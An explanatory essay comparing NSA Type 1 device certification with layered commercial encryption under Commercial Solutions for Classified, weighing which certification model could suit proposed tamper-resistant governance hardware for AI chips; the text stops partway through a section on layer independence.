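# NSA Type 1 Certification and Commercial Solutions for Classified: Two Ways to Certify Security Hardware, and Which Would Suit AI Chip Controls

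## The two models and the AI chip question

The US National Security Agency (NSA) decides which equipment may encrypt the US government's classified information. It certifies individual devices, usually called Type 1 products, that manufacturers build for this purpose. It also publishes designs in which an agency buys two ordinary commercial products and passes its data through both, under a programme named Commercial Solutions for Classified (CSfC). Researchers have proposed security hardware for AI chips that would need to earn similar trust from a more suspicious audience, including rival governments, and the two NSA models are examples of how to earn it.

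### What an encryptor does, and who may approve one

An encryptor is a device or program that uses a secret key and a mathematical procedure, called an algorithm, to turn readable data into data that nobody can read without the right key. It usually sits at the edge of a protected network, where it encrypts everything going out and decrypts everything coming in. Engineers call the readable side red and the encrypted side black.

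A federal agency with classified information cannot use any encryptor it likes, as a private company can. Its computers count as national security systems, a category in US law that also covers intelligence work and military command, and an interagency body called the Committee on National Security Systems (CNSS) writes the security rules for them. The April 2015 edition of its glossary, Instruction 4009, defines "NSA-approved cryptography" as an approved algorithm, an implementation approved for protecting classified information in a particular environment, and an infrastructure for managing the keys (CNSS, 2015).

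The encryption algorithm is the easy part of securing a device. The Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) is public and free to use, and NSA's FAQ on CSfC lists AES with a 256-bit key among the algorithms for data up to Top Secret. But a device that runs AES flawlessly can still expose its data because of weaknesses elsewhere. Its random-number generator may produce keys that an attacker can guess. A software bug may let data bypass the encryption, or somebody may have altered the unit between the factory and the customer. The circuitry may also radiate the readable data as a faint signal, a problem governments study under the name TEMPEST.

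Assurance is the evidence and procedure that justify confidence that a device does what its maker claims, even under attack. CNSS describes it as "grounds for confidence" that a system's security controls work as applied. People provide it by examining the design, testing units, watching the factory and following up on flaws after the sale. Two equally secure encryptors could have very different assurance if someone has examined only one of them.

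### Type 1: an official term that has lost its entry

The name Type 1 comes from a four-step scale. In the April 2010 edition of its glossary, CNSS defined a Type 1 product as "cryptographic equipment, assembly or component classified or certified by NSA" to encrypt and decrypt classified and sensitive national security information. Makers had to follow "established NSA business processes" and use NSA-approved algorithms. The device protected information only when loaded with the right kind of key. CNSS reserved such products for systems "requiring the most stringent protection mechanisms".

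Type 2 products ranked below Type 1 and protected unclassified national security information. Type 3 products followed commercial standards and protected sensitive but unclassified data. Type 4 products were commercial ones that neither NSA nor the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had certified for any government use.

CNSS marked all four entries as candidates for deletion in 2010, and the 2015 edition omits them. It instead defines "NSA-approved product" in almost the same words as the old Type 1 entry, but without the sentence about the most stringent protection. The entry *NSA approved product* in NIST's online glossary has the same wording and cites the 2015 edition.

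The old name is still in use. NSA writes that CSfC "has not replaced Type 1". General Dynamics Mission Systems, which makes Type 1 devices and has every reason to warn buyers off CSfC, labels them "High Assurance (Type 1)" in its sales sheet *High Assurance Encryption Secures Your Critical Missions*. In each case, the name means an encryption device that NSA itself has certified for protecting classified US government information.

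That certification comes in more than one grade. CNSS's *Cryptographic High Value Products* (2012) created a category for information up to Secret that is less of an administrative burden on holders than the older categories of controlled equipment. General Dynamics Mission Systems says its Type 1 devices are for Top Secret information and specially compartmented intelligence.

Type 1 devices are what procurement officials call government off-the-shelf equipment (GOTS), made for government, as opposed to commercial off-the-shelf equipment (COTS), which anyone can buy. The label refers to the customer and who controls the design; the manufacturer is often a private company. Curtiss-Wright's *Data-At-Rest Encryption Series* (2023), a set of papers by a supplier of defence electronics, describes Type 1 as the GOTS option for encrypting stored data. It also warns that much of the information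 about Type 1 is classified, which limits every public account. An outsider can learn in outline how NSA evaluates a Type 1 candidate, but must take a good deal of the evidence on trust.

### From government equipment to commercial layers

Under the older arrangement, NSA acted as the central buyer of security equipment. It paid for development and sometimes ran production, and nobody could modify the security parts of a product without its approval. CNSS's 2010 glossary still had an entry for this "traditional" programme, but that entry was also marked for deletion.

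In the 1980s NSA began to open the making and selling of security equipment to commercial companies, though it still judged each product itself. Under the Authorized Vendor Program, according to OpenSecurityTraining's *CISSP Glossary v1.1*, a company that already made a device under NSA contract could build more units than the contract called for and sell them directly to eligible buyers, typically government bodies and their contractors. Under the Commercial COMSEC Evaluation Program (COMSEC is short for communications security), companies designed and built products with NSA's guidance, and NSA evaluated them.

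NSA later accepted public algorithms for protecting classified information, starting with AES. NIATEC's *Policies*, a list of CNSS documents, includes a June 2003 fact sheet on using AES for national security systems. NSA kept a classified set of algorithms, Suite A, for some categories of restricted, mission-critical information, and also assembled Suite B, which CNSS in 2010 called suitable for both classified and unclassified systems and useful for working with allies. Public algorithms mattered a great deal because manufacturers could now use in ordinary products the same mathematics that NSA accepted for secrets. After a CNSS memorandum in 2015, the Commercial National Security Algorithm (CNSA) suite replaced Suite B. For CSfC, NSA specifies CNSA's AES-256 for confidentiality, its RSA, Diffie-Hellman and elliptic-curve methods for signatures and key exchange, and its SHA-384 for detecting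 altered data.

NSA introduced CSfC next. According to its web page *Commercial Solutions for Classified Program*, first posted on 21 March 2012, government customers wanted the newest commercial technology immediately, and layered commercial products would give them secure communications "in months, not years". (FedTech's *A Guide to Commercial Solutions for Classified (CSfC) Capability Products* (2021) puts the start in 2016, but NSA's page predates that.) NSA said in 2012 that it would look first to commercial solutions and keep GOTS for customers who already had it or whose needs nothing else could meet.

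That is still the position, now stated more firmly. NSA policy requires agencies to consider CSfC first, but NSA says only that a CSfC design may be able to replace a Taclane, a widely used Type 1 network encryptor, depending on the requirements and on the official who has to accept the risk. NSA also still promotes the programme's speed. On the current landing page, *Commercial Solutions for Classified (CSfC)*, it promises to deliver secure solutions "quickly".

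### How two layers replace one device

Suppose two offices want to exchange classified files over the public internet. With Type 1 equipment, each office installs one certified encryptor, which takes the data from red to black in a single step. With CSfC, each office installs two commercial products. The inner one encrypts the data, and the outer one encrypts the result. Data encrypted by only the inner product is gray, and data encrypted by both is black. Someone tapping the internet line has to defeat both products to read anything, whereas someone who reaches the gray network inside the building has to defeat only the inner one. That is presumably why NSA lets an agency connect a Wi-Fi hotspot only to the black network, not between the inner and outer encryptors.

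CNSS formally calls such an arrangement an "NSA-approved commercial solution," meaning several commercial products in a layered configuration that meets the security needs of a given use when the agency implements it properly. NSA publishes the layered designs as capability packages, which name no vendors. The four packages cover mobile devices, wireless networks on a campus, links between sites, and data at rest, meaning data stored on a machine that is switched off or not yet unlocked.

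A CSfC component is a commercial product with public algorithms that an independent laboratory has evaluated under the National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP), the US body that oversees such evaluations. On the 2010 scale, that description fitted Type 3, the grade for sensitive but unclassified data, but CSfC lets an agency put two such products in series and send classified data through them. Nearly all the extra confidence has to come from the layering and the rules for building it.

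The change also split responsibility for risk, which NSA describes as shared under CSfC. A senior official, the Deputy National Manager for National Security Systems, accepts the risk inherent in the published design. The authorizing official, who formally accepts the risk of operating a system for the agency using it, is responsible for whether the installed equipment matches that design and continues to match it. A Type 1 customer also has an authorizing official, but NSA evaluates the whole device before the customer receives it.

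Three CNSS policies set the terms:

- Under Policy 7, dated 9 December 2015, any US department or agency that uses CSfC must meet a minimum set of security measures, choose components only from NSA's approved list and register the result with NSA.
- In Policy 11, dated 1 June 2013, CNSS gave preference to layered commercial products on national security systems and laid down how agencies evaluate and buy both COTS and GOTS security products.
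- Under Policy 15, agencies must protect national security systems with the CNSA algorithms.

### The AI chip hardware and the question it raises

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes adding two parts to the specialised chips that train and run AI models. The guarantee processor is a small, auditable processor that sits between the AI chip and everything else and can access the data and instructions passing in and out. It can sign statements about how the owner used the chip, for instance that training a model took less than a stated amount of computation, without disclosing the details. Its operators can also set it to enforce rules, such as a licence requirement for very large training runs. The secure enclosure is a tamper-resistant casing around the AI chip and the guarantee processor. If someone tries to break in, a detection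 system erases the secrets inside, including the key that signs the statements, and can also permanently disable the AI chip.

Someone has to vouch for such a device because the people who rely on its statements don't hold it. An agency that buys an encryptor wants it to work and keeps it under guard, but the owner of an AI chip may gain from a guarantee processor that signs false statements, and has the chip in their own building for years. A regulator or a foreign government sees only the signatures.

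NSA's own designs show how large that difference is. The CSfC package for stored data can keep the contents of a lost laptop confidential, but NSA states that it does not protect the laptop's integrity once the machine is outside an approved user's control. Nobody should therefore assume that a laptop still works as designed after a stranger has had it. From a regulator's point of view, every AI chip in a private or foreign data centre is already under the control of someone it cannot assume is trustworthy.

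Petrie and colleagues want the device to stand in for a neutral inspector, because they think it extremely difficult to find an inspector that all the major powers would trust. But the powers would then have to trust the device, and therefore whoever examined it. The proposal addresses this with a fully open-source design that anyone can audit, a supply chain monitored to every party's satisfaction, and an enclosure that resists state-level attackers. Somebody still has to check that real units meet those conditions and convince governments that had no part in the check. An American agency can rely on NSA's approval, but the Chinese government probably would not accept it. NSA's evaluation method, however, could carry over to AI chips.

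In Type 1 certification, specialists study a single design and its manufacture at length, and the device's security depends on their missing nothing that matters. CSfC layers two ordinary products, accepts that each will have flaws, and relies on an attacker needing a usable flaw in both at the same time. If the layers fail independently, the chance of losing both is the two individual chances multiplied together, so two mediocre products can be more secure than one very good device. But if a single bug, supplier or careless administrator can open both layers, the multiplication no longer holds and the second product may add very little.

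## The case for one purpose-built, government-certified device

Type 1 equipment has no second layer of protection, and its defenders think it doesn't need one. They argue that NSA's evaluators can examine the whole design of a device that a company builds for the government, and that they control how the company builds and ships it. They also argue that the evaluators know how foreign intelligence services attack equipment, because NSA itself collects intelligence from foreign communications. If all three claims are true, the evaluators can find weaknesses that a commercial manufacturer wouldn't know to look for, and one device they have examined may be safer than two that they know much less about.

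### What the manufacturers and NSA claim

The boldest claims deserve some suspicion because they come from companies that sell Type 1 equipment. General Dynamics claims in *Test Your Knowledge*, its online quiz for buyers, that the entire supply chain behind a Type 1 product must be "trusted and verified", while CSfC products come from an "unverified" one. It also claims that NSA's certification takes the cyber security risk away from the customer's authorizing official. General Dynamics Mission Systems says in its sales sheet that military needs drive the design of its Taclane encryptors, whereas the commercial market drives the design of CSfC components.

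One encryptor is usually smaller and lighter than two and uses less power, which matters a great deal in an aircraft. Mercury Systems, another manufacturer, says in a press release that its certified storage encryptor, JDAR, weighs less than a pound and is about the size of a smartphone (ASDNews, *Mercury's Advanced Encryptor Receives Certification from NSA*, 2022). The advantage isn't universal, though, because a CSfC layer can be software, which adds no weight.

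NSA makes a narrower case, that only government equipment can meet some needs. NSA doesn't name those needs in its CSfC FAQ, but a Defense Department checklist contains one example. According to STIG Viewer (2025), a site that republishes these checklists, an application must use Type 1 encryption to store intelligence about sources and methods, meaning information that could reveal how the government learned something. For other classified data in storage, the checklist requires only NIST-certified cryptography, and only if the owner of the information asks for it.

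Controlling satellites may be another such need. In May 2023, Viasat announced that NSA had certified its KG-255XJ for the links between ground stations and satellites, including the commands that steer the satellites (SatNews, *Viasat nexgen Ground-to-Space encryption solution achieves NSA Type-1 certification*, 2023). None of the four CSfC capability packages is about protecting those links.

### From sponsor to certificate

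A Type 1 product normally starts with a government customer. Under the arrangement described on NSA's *User Partnership Program* web page, archived in 2012, the agency that wants the device pays a company to develop it. NSA works with the agency's program manager to set the security requirements, then evaluates the product and authorises its use.

NSA's *Commercial COMSEC Evaluation Program* describes a scheme under which a company with its own idea for a product could apply without a customer's contract. NSA had "limited" resources for evaluation, so it chose which proposals to take on by comparing them with national needs. With or without a contract, the company filled in a questionnaire about the product and sent a detailed proposal, which NSA reviewed for its technology and market. The security evaluation began only after the company and NSA had signed a legal agreement.

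In practice, a sponsor seems nearly essential even for a commercial developer. Curtiss-Wright writes that a new Type 1 device normally needs the backing of a significant "program of record", an established programme with its own defence funding. Such a programme funds the development and gives NSA a reason to spend time on the project. NSA also develops some devices itself with a secret budget, and the public doesn't hear about them.

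A checklist from the Aerospace Corporation, which advises the US government on space programmes, gives the clearest public view of the next steps. The program office signs a memorandum of agreement with NSA that settles which services NSA will provide, who pays for them and who is responsible for what. Early on, the office works out where the system needs to encrypt the data it sends and stores, and looks for existing government devices that could do this. It signs a separate agreement with NSA for each new product that needs certification.

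The requirements come next. NSA's general set for Type 1 encryptors, the Information Assurance Security Requirements Directive (IASRD), is classified, but *Space Segment Information Assurance Guidance for Mission Success* (Belz, 2011), an unclassified Aerospace Corporation report for the Air Force, describes it briefly. According to the report, NSA wrote the IASRD to protect classified information from "determined national adversaries" and structured it so that a programme can tailor it to a particular application. The directive covers the development process as well as the technology.

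The Aerospace Corporation's checklist also mentions a Technical Security Requirements Document for each product, which presumably turns the general rules into specific ones, though neither source describes the link. The manufacturer and the contractor who will install the device in a larger system must each understand this document and have a plan to meet its requirements.

One early choice is which algorithms the device will run. According to Curtiss-Wright, Type 1 devices can use the public CNSA algorithms or the classified Suite A. The company lists nine algorithms believed to belong to Suite A, including BATON, FIREFLY and SKIPJACK, and warns that there may be more. Only Type 1 devices under the strictest handling rules may contain Suite A algorithms, so a CSfC product can't use them.

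NSA then follows the design as it develops. The Aerospace Corporation wants "bidirectional traceability", which means that engineers can trace any requirement to the part of the design that meets it, and any part back to the requirement behind it. For example, if the device must erase its keys when someone opens the case, the documents should show which sensor and which circuit do this. Tracing back from the parts can also reveal a circuit that matches no requirement, which might be a leftover, a mistake or a deliberate addition. NSA and the program office approve the documents, and NSA holds technical review boards along the way. According to the checklist, disagreements and inadequate documents can delay the certificate.

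The evaluation itself combines testing with formal analysis. Curtiss-Wright lists the main subjects:

- *Cryptographic security*: whether the device runs its algorithms correctly and protects its keys.
- *Functional security*: whether it does its job and nothing else. This presumably includes its behaviour on failure, since an encryptor with a broken part should stop sending data altogether rather than send it unencrypted.
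- *Tamper resistance*: what somebody can learn or change by opening the case or probing the circuits.
- *Stray emissions*: whether the electronics leak readable data, the TEMPEST problem.
- *Manufacturing and distribution*: whether anyone could alter a unit in the factory or on its way to the customer.

The list comes with the phrase "among other things", and Curtiss-Wright can't publish the pass marks. Certification often takes 18 months or longer.

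NSA certifies each device for a stated use. It approves the device up to a particular classification level, and it may also decide whether the device can work without a guard or operator nearby. The publicly known examples vary considerably.

| Device | What it encrypts | Highest level | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viasat KG-255XJ | Links to satellites | Top Secret, including compartmented intelligence | SatNews |
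| General Dynamics KG-204 | Stored data, including in unattended vehicles | Top Secret, including compartmented intelligence | Curtiss-Wright |
| Taclane-Nano | Network traffic | Top Secret, including compartmented intelligence | General Dynamics Mission Systems |
| Taclane-C175N | Network traffic | Secret | General Dynamics Mission Systems |
| Mercury JDAR | Stored data | Secret | ASDNews |
| General Dynamics DaR-400E | Stored data | Secret | Curtiss-Wright |

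Careless installation can make a certified device insecure. The Aerospace Corporation wants engineers to plan separate power, grounding and connections for the red (unencrypted) and black (encrypted) sides when they lay out the equipment racks, because the cables may need their own conduits or shielding. A specialist in stray emissions then has to approve the finished installation. The customer therefore has more to do than General Dynamics implies when it claims to lift the risk from the authorizing official.

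### Keys, custody and export

NSA supplies the keys for some Type 1 devices. According to Curtiss-Wright, General Dynamics' KG-204 storage encryptor uses keys that NSA makes and classifies, while its DaR-400E generates its own. A KG-204 customer must therefore guard the keys as well as the device. Supplying keys also gives NSA some control long after the sale, because it can stop delivering them if it no longer trusts an algorithm.

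The devices are subject to two grades of custody rules. Most of the older equipment falls under the stricter grade, for controlled cryptographic items (CCI). According to a government briefing quoted by Curtiss-Wright, users must protect CCI at least as well as money or other high-value property. Devices and keys travel through a special distribution system of accounts, each with a custodian personally responsible for everything in it. The custodian signs for each item on arrival and releases it only to authorised people who need it for their jobs. Some military departments may send CCI through their normal supply system instead.

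These rules date back at least to an old Defense Investigative Service supplement for contractors, which set minimum requirements for acquiring, moving, guarding and disposing of CCI, accounting for keys, and reporting security lapses.

The lighter grade is for cryptographic high value products (CHVP), which may contain only public algorithms. Of the two Taclanes in the table, the Taclane-Nano is a CCI device that runs both classified and public algorithms, while the Taclane-C175N is a CHVP that runs only public ones. General Dynamics says that customers can handle the C175N much like ordinary computer equipment, and recommends CHVP devices for unmanned vehicles and for places where troops may have to leave equipment behind. That makes sense because the algorithms are public, so an enemy who takes the device apart won't learn a secret one.

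US allies can't freely buy Type 1 equipment. Curtiss-Wright expects US arms export rules to cover nearly every Type 1 device. With US approval, a company may be able to export one to the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia or New Zealand, the other members of the Five Eyes intelligence partnership. A vehicle containing a Type 1 encryptor might not be exportable to Japan, France or Germany.

### One device in use: the KG-204

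General Dynamics Mission Systems makes the KG-204, and Curtiss-Wright sells a network storage unit with two of them inside. Nearly everything public about how the KG-204 is used therefore comes from a company that profits from it. A US government customer that Curtiss-Wright doesn't name paid to develop both the encryptor and the storage unit, so other agencies can buy either without paying for the design again.

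NSA certified the KG-204 for compartmented Top Secret intelligence and for unattended operation. In 2020, Curtiss-Wright wrote that most of the Type 1 storage encryptors it had identified were not approved for unattended operation. The CHVP handling grade stops at Secret, so the KG-204 must be a CCI device.

Suppose an agency puts the storage unit in a surveillance drone. Before the flight, the ground crew loads mission plans, maps and a classified key from NSA. In the air, the KG-204 encrypts the sensor data before the removable drive stores it. If the drone crashes in hostile territory, nobody is on board to cut the power or erase the key, so the device has to protect the key by itself. Whoever finds the wreck should get only unreadable data.

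If the drone lands safely, someone still has to move the drive to an analyst, and certification makes that much easier. NSA certified the KG-202, a related General Dynamics encryptor, for Top Secret data. Defense Daily, a trade publication, reported that government staff can send drives encrypted with it by commercial carrier, without the slow and expensive procedures for moving highly classified material. NSA probably would not allow this if it expected a rival intelligence service to break the encryption.

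But the encryptor is a small part of the system. The two KG-204s make up 19% of the storage unit's cost, 22% of its weight, 24% of its power use and 8.5% of its volume. The rest includes a processor, an operating system, application software and network connections, and Curtiss-Wright doesn't claim that the KG-204's certificate covers them. Readable data passes through these parts before it reaches the encryptor, so a bug in the operating system could leak it.

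### Testing the premises

NSA appears to see much more of the design than an ordinary customer. It agrees on the requirements, approves the documents and sits on review boards while the engineers are still working. An evaluator who finds a weakness at that stage can have the engineers redesign a circuit, while one who first sees the finished product can only accept it, reject it or ask for a fix.

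However, an evaluator could have every design file for a modern chip and still not know everything the chip can do. In 2011 Belz pointed out that chips with more than 100 million logic gates had become about as complex as large software systems, and chips have since grown far larger. Designers also bought ready-made blocks of circuitry from other companies, and he thought there was a very real risk that some of these contained hidden functions. The case for a Type 1 device is therefore strongest when the device does one simple job, and it weakens as the device gets more complicated.

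The close relationship has another drawback. NSA writes the requirements, works with the developer, judges the result and approves its use. If its specialists overlook an attack when they write the requirements, NSA will probably overlook it in the evaluation too. CSfC at least involves outside laboratories and two manufacturers, whereas Type 1 relies on NSA to catch its own mistakes. NSA also has a limited number of evaluators. Another NSA page from the period, *Certified Product Sales and Support*, promoted a scheme for selling certified equipment partly because it made "relatively limited" demands on NSA's resources.

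The strongest argument for a government-certified device is that NSA knows how states attack equipment, and its evaluators can test the device against attack methods that the government keeps secret. Publishing such a method in a list of tests would teach it to every reader and reveal to the state using it that NSA had found out. Classified requirements avoid both problems. A commercial manufacturer can't design against an attack it hasn't been told about, and a laboratory working from a public checklist can't test for it.

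This advantage is also limited because NSA can test only for the attacks it knows about when it certifies a device. NSA also has mixed motives, since keeping a weakness secret may help it spy on other users of the same technology. It has good reason to fix flaws in Type 1 devices, which would expose its own government's secrets, but foreign governments don't have the same assurance.

The evidence on the supply chain is weaker. Curtiss-Wright lists manufacturing and distribution among the subjects of the evaluation, and the custody rules still apply after the device leaves the factory. But the claim that everyone in the chain is "trusted and verified" comes from a company that sells the certified devices. No public source shows how far down the chain NSA looks, which could be anywhere from the company that assembles the device to the factory that makes the chips.

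Belz's advice for satellite programmes gives an idea of what strict control would involve. He wanted only US citizens to write the software and design the hardware, and approved designs to be digitally signed so that any change would be detected. For the most critical software, he recommended developers with security clearances, working in a classified or isolated environment. He was less strict about chip manufacturing, asking for "trusted foundries" only "as available". If that exception also applies to Type 1 equipment, some of its chips may come from ordinary commercial factories.

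### The objection from secrecy

Type 1's excellent reputation may be entirely deserved, but outsiders can't check. NSA classifies the requirements and doesn't publish the evaluation results or the Suite A algorithms. Most of what the public learns about a particular device comes from the manufacturer's announcement that it has passed. Outsiders can't work out how many candidates fail, how often NSA later finds flaws in devices it has certified, or whether its evaluators are better than those at a good commercial laboratory.

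Defenders of this secrecy reasonably answer that it makes an attacker's job harder, because an enemy who doesn't know the design or the tests has to start from nothing. The people who depend on the device also don't need public evidence. An army unit can rely on NSA because both work for the same government and both lose if the device fails.

Keeping a design secret protects a device less than it seems to. Armies lose equipment, and a design that is safe only while it stays secret stops being safe after the first capture. NSA seems to accept this to some degree, since it allows public algorithms for Top Secret information and certifies CHVP devices that contain no secret algorithm. Public algorithms also have the advantage that researchers all over the world have tried to break them, while only people with clearances can try to break Suite A.

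The second half holds up well, but only for the US government and the few allies who can obtain the equipment. Rival governments can't see the evidence, and they don't trust NSA to judge it for them.

Most of what makes the evaluation thorough doesn't depend on secrecy. Evaluators could work with the engineers from the first drawing, trace every requirement to a circuit, inspect the factory, track each unit to its destination, and still publish all the documents. Belz thought that a good deal of the IASRD could apply to equipment that does no encryption. An open evaluation would mainly lose the tests for attacks that a government refuses to describe in public.

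## The case for two layered commercial products

NSA runs both programmes. Under its internal Policy 3-14, a layered commercial solution "shall be the first option considered" when someone needs to protect information, according to NSA's briefing slides, *Commercial Solutions for Classified*. That policy binds only NSA and its military partner organisation, the Central Security Service, but CNSS Policy 11 sets a similar preference for other agencies.

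NSA's preference for CSfC is evidence in its favour because NSA knows the classified side of both models and, unlike General Dynamics, has no product line to sell. But NSA claims only that layered commercial products can give "adequate protection", not that they protect better than a Type 1 device. It also has other reasons to like them, such as speed and access to new technology, and it still uses Type 1 where that suits the job better.

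### Four designs, many systems

The case for Type 1 depends heavily on NSA's specialists and their knowledge of how states attack equipment. CSfC relies on the same specialists, but they study a design that any number of agencies can then build from approved products. Under Type 1, they have to evaluate each new device, and NSA has few evaluators.

NSA describes a fairly thorough study. Its staff model the risks of the design and of prototypes, analyse the standards, protocols and algorithms, test the package's security and put it through an independent senior review. They keep part of the result secret, but according to NSA's *CSfC Customer Handbook*, people with the right clearances can request a classified risk assessment. An official deciding whether to use a package may therefore learn about dangers that NSA wouldn't describe in public.

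NSA says the IASRD, the classified directive behind Type 1 encryptors, plays no part in the public requirements for individual commercial products. A commercial encryptor may therefore never undergo some of the tests that a Taclane has to pass, so the layered design has to compensate for any tests it misses.

The four capability packages deal with different places where data is exposed:

- *Multi-Site Connectivity* joins two or more networks of the same classification level across a network that the agency doesn't trust. Each encryption layer can use Internet Protocol Security (IPsec), a standard for encrypting traffic between two points on a network. One of the two can instead use Media Access Control Security (MACsec), which encrypts a single network link.
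- *Mobile Access* connects phones, tablets and laptops from outside, for example over a domestic cellular network. Both tunnels end on the device itself. The outer one uses IPsec, and the inner one uses either IPsec or Transport Layer Security (TLS), the standard that also protects web pages.
- *Campus WLAN* does a similar job for portable devices on an organisation's own Wi-Fi.
- *Data at Rest* puts two layers of encryption on stored data. The protection ends once the user has logged in to both, and the authorizing official has to define when a device counts as lost.

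NSA divides the requirements in a package into threshold and objective requirements. A threshold requirement is the minimum, and an objective requirement is an improvement that may become the minimum in a later version, so an agency can see what it will probably have to buy next. NSA posts draft packages for comment but doesn't let anyone register a system against a draft. It reviews the packages twice a year and, according to its slides, aims to publish revisions every 18 to 24 months. NSA has been updating packages for over a decade, from version 1.0 of a multi-site package, dated 17 August 2012, to a version of its successor dated 2 March 2023 on NSA's *Capability Packages* page.

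### One product's way onto the list

An agency has to implement the design with products from NSA's *CSfC Components List*, and a product needs several approvals to be listed. Juniper's SRX1600, for example, is listed as a firewall, an intrusion prevention system and a VPN (virtual private network) gateway. A VPN gateway sits at the edge of an office network and encrypts the traffic going to another office.

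A company in Juniper's position starts with a protection profile, the public list of security requirements and tests for one kind of product. NSA develops these profiles with people from industry, government and universities. Every maker's gateway must meet the same requirements, however it works inside, and a second laboratory should be able to repeat the tests. A company can read the whole profile before it designs anything, whereas a Type 1 manufacturer must first get NSA's permission to see the classified requirements.

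The company then pays an independent laboratory to evaluate the product under the Common Criteria, an international system for testing security products. The product must comply exactly with the profile. If NIAP accepts the laboratory's results, it issues a certificate and adds the product to its own list of compliant products. Teron Labs evaluated the SRX1600, which was certified on 18 March 2025. NIAP can also recognise evaluations done abroad against the profiles it has approved.

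CSfC requires more than NIAP's certificate. Some profiles let the manufacturer choose among options, and NSA requires particular ones. For instance, if a profile allowed either a 128-bit or a 256-bit AES key, NSA would require 256 bits. The handbook also requires certification under the Federal Information Processing Standards (FIPS), which for encryption means that a laboratory has tested the product's cryptographic module against a standard maintained by NIST.

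The company also fills in a questionnaire and signs a memorandum of agreement with NSA, in which it promises to fix vulnerabilities "in a timely fashion". NSA can still refuse the product based on the company's past willingness to fix flaws, its supply chain, any foreign ownership or influence, and how customers would use the product. A company that neglects its promise risks its future listings, so the agreement has some force even though "timely" is vague.

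General Dynamics is therefore unfair when it calls the CSfC supply chain "unverified". NSA considers the supply chain before it lists a product, and the agency that will use a component has to assess it again first. But neither check sounds as strict as the special distribution system for CCI, and NSA is no more open here about how far down the chain it looks.

NSA says it doesn't list a product until NIAP has finished validating it, but the only entry under authentication servers, a Cisco product, has the status "NIAP Validation Ongoing" next to a certification date in September 2023. The status may be out of date, but anyone relying on the list would want to check.

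According to NSA's slides, a product normally stays on the list for two to three years and moves to an archive when NIAP removes it from its own list. An agency already using an archived product can keep it temporarily but must replace it when renewing its registration, changing the system, or facing a security risk that NSA considers serious enough.

Open-source products can qualify too. They need a responsible sponsor and an NSA-approved plan for taking them through the evaluation and keeping them patched afterwards.

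### One agency's way to approval

Suppose an agency wants to link two offices that handle information at the same classification level. It picks the Multi-Site Connectivity package and contacts NSA before buying anything, as NSA strongly encourages. It then chooses two products from the components list, the SRX1600 for the outer layer and a Cisco Secure Firewall 3100 model for the inner layer.

The agency can do the work itself or hire a trusted integrator, a company that NSA has vetted for building these systems. At least one member of the integrator's team needs a clearance matching the data. The integrator must also meet at least one general quality standard, such as ISO 9000, though these standards have more to do with well-run processes than with skill at defeating spies. The integrator can't approve the finished system.

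The agency builds the system, tests it under controlled conditions, and fills in a checklist explaining briefly how the system meets each requirement in the package. Along with the checklist, NSA asks for:

- a registration form and network diagrams
- a description of how the agency will operate the system
- a plan for keeping it running in an emergency
- the rules for issuing the digital certificates that its components use to identify each other
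- the test results.

An older version of NSA's *Multi-Site Connectivity Registration Form* also includes the system's location and the classification of its data. NSA staff will review the papers before the authorizing official signs them, which keeps the agency from registering a system with an obvious mistake.

If the system departs from the package, the agency has to request a deviation. A review board considers the request, then a technical advisory council does, and then NSA's Cybersecurity Directorate decides. Without this procedure, agencies with unusual needs would have to abandon CSfC or quietly break its rules. But each deviation moves the system further from the design that NSA studied, so a system with many deviations benefits less from that study.

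An agency may need a deviation even when it follows NSA's advice. One of Cisco's listed gateways is software that runs on VMware's ESXi, a program that lets one server act as several. The laboratory evaluated the gateway on ESXi 7.0, but on the components list, NSA tells agencies to run it on ESXi 8.0 and request a deviation. Commercial software changes faster than anyone can evaluate it, and the deviation procedure at least records that an agency is using a configuration the laboratory didn't test.

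Once satisfied, NSA sends a letter acknowledging the registration, normally for one year. The authorizing official must still decide whether to let the system operate, and the letter is only one of the documents the official considers. NSA's slides also mention the Defense Department's configuration guides, monitoring tools, patching, acceptance tests and user training.

NSA sends reminders 120, 60 and 30 days before the registration expires. To renew, the agency must show that its system complies with the newest version of the package. If NSA publishes a new version the day after an agency renews, the agency has about a year to comply, and it must tell NSA if it makes a change in the meantime that leaves the system noncompliant. The deadline is a strength of CSfC because once NSA corrects a weakness in the published design, every registered system must adopt the correction or lose its registration.

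### A message between two offices

Once the system is approved, a clerk in the first office emails a classified document to a colleague in the second. The email leaves the clerk's computer unencrypted and crosses the office's red network to the Cisco gateway. The gateway encrypts each packet, including the internal addresses of the sender and recipient, and adds a new address label that shows only the Cisco gateway at the other office.

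The result crosses the gray network to the Juniper gateway, which encrypts everything again with a different key. The new label shows only the Juniper gateway at the far end. The data, now black, goes through a firewall to the internet. The agency needs such a firewall at each office when it uses the public internet. At the far end, the Juniper gateway removes the outer layer and the Cisco gateway removes the inner one.

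Each pair of gateways sets up its own tunnel. The gateways identify each other by digital certificates, then use a key-exchange method to agree on a secret without sending it over the line. NSA specifies 3,072-bit keys for RSA and Diffie-Hellman, or the P-384 curve for the elliptic-curve methods. Each tunnel can also detect packets altered on the way. Someone who obtains the Juniper tunnel's key can't use it to open the Cisco tunnel.

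An eavesdropper on the internet line would see different things depending on which tunnels they can decrypt:

| Tunnels the attacker can decrypt | What the attacker learns from the internet line |
|---|---|
| Neither | The addresses of the two outer gateways, when they exchange data and roughly how much |
| Outer only | The addresses of the two inner gateways as well, but the email remains encrypted |
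| Inner only | No more than with neither, because the outer tunnel still covers everything |
| Both | The whole email, with the internal addresses of the sender and recipient |

Breaking only the inner tunnel doesn't expose data on the internet, where the outer tunnel still protects it, but it does expose data on the gray network. The agency therefore has to guard the gray network even though the data there is encrypted. An attacker who takes over the Juniper gateway, rather than only decrypting its traffic, can also use it to attack the Cisco gateway directly.

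If researchers announce a serious flaw in the Juniper gateway, the Cisco tunnel keeps protecting the email while the agency installs a fix or switches to another listed product. An attacker may record the traffic in the meantime, but the recording is still encrypted once. An agency with a single Type 1 encryptor is probably less likely to face such an announcement, but if it does, it has no second layer and must either shut down the link or keep using it despite the flaw. Having time to respond is the strongest reason to prefer CSfC, but the agency has that time only if the two gateways don't share the flaw.

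The two tunnels protect data only between their own ends. NSA gives the example of data sent from site A to site C through site B, where a gateway removes both layers. Somebody at B could then read the data, so B must be as trusted as A and C. NSA doesn't count a government encryptor combined with a commercial one as a CSfC solution, and calls the mix neither typical nor necessarily recommended.

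### When two layers count as independent

An agency can meet NSA's independence rule in two ways. It usually buys the two layers from different manufacturers, as in the Cisco and Juniper example. NSA accepts this without requiring either company to document how its product differs from the other's.

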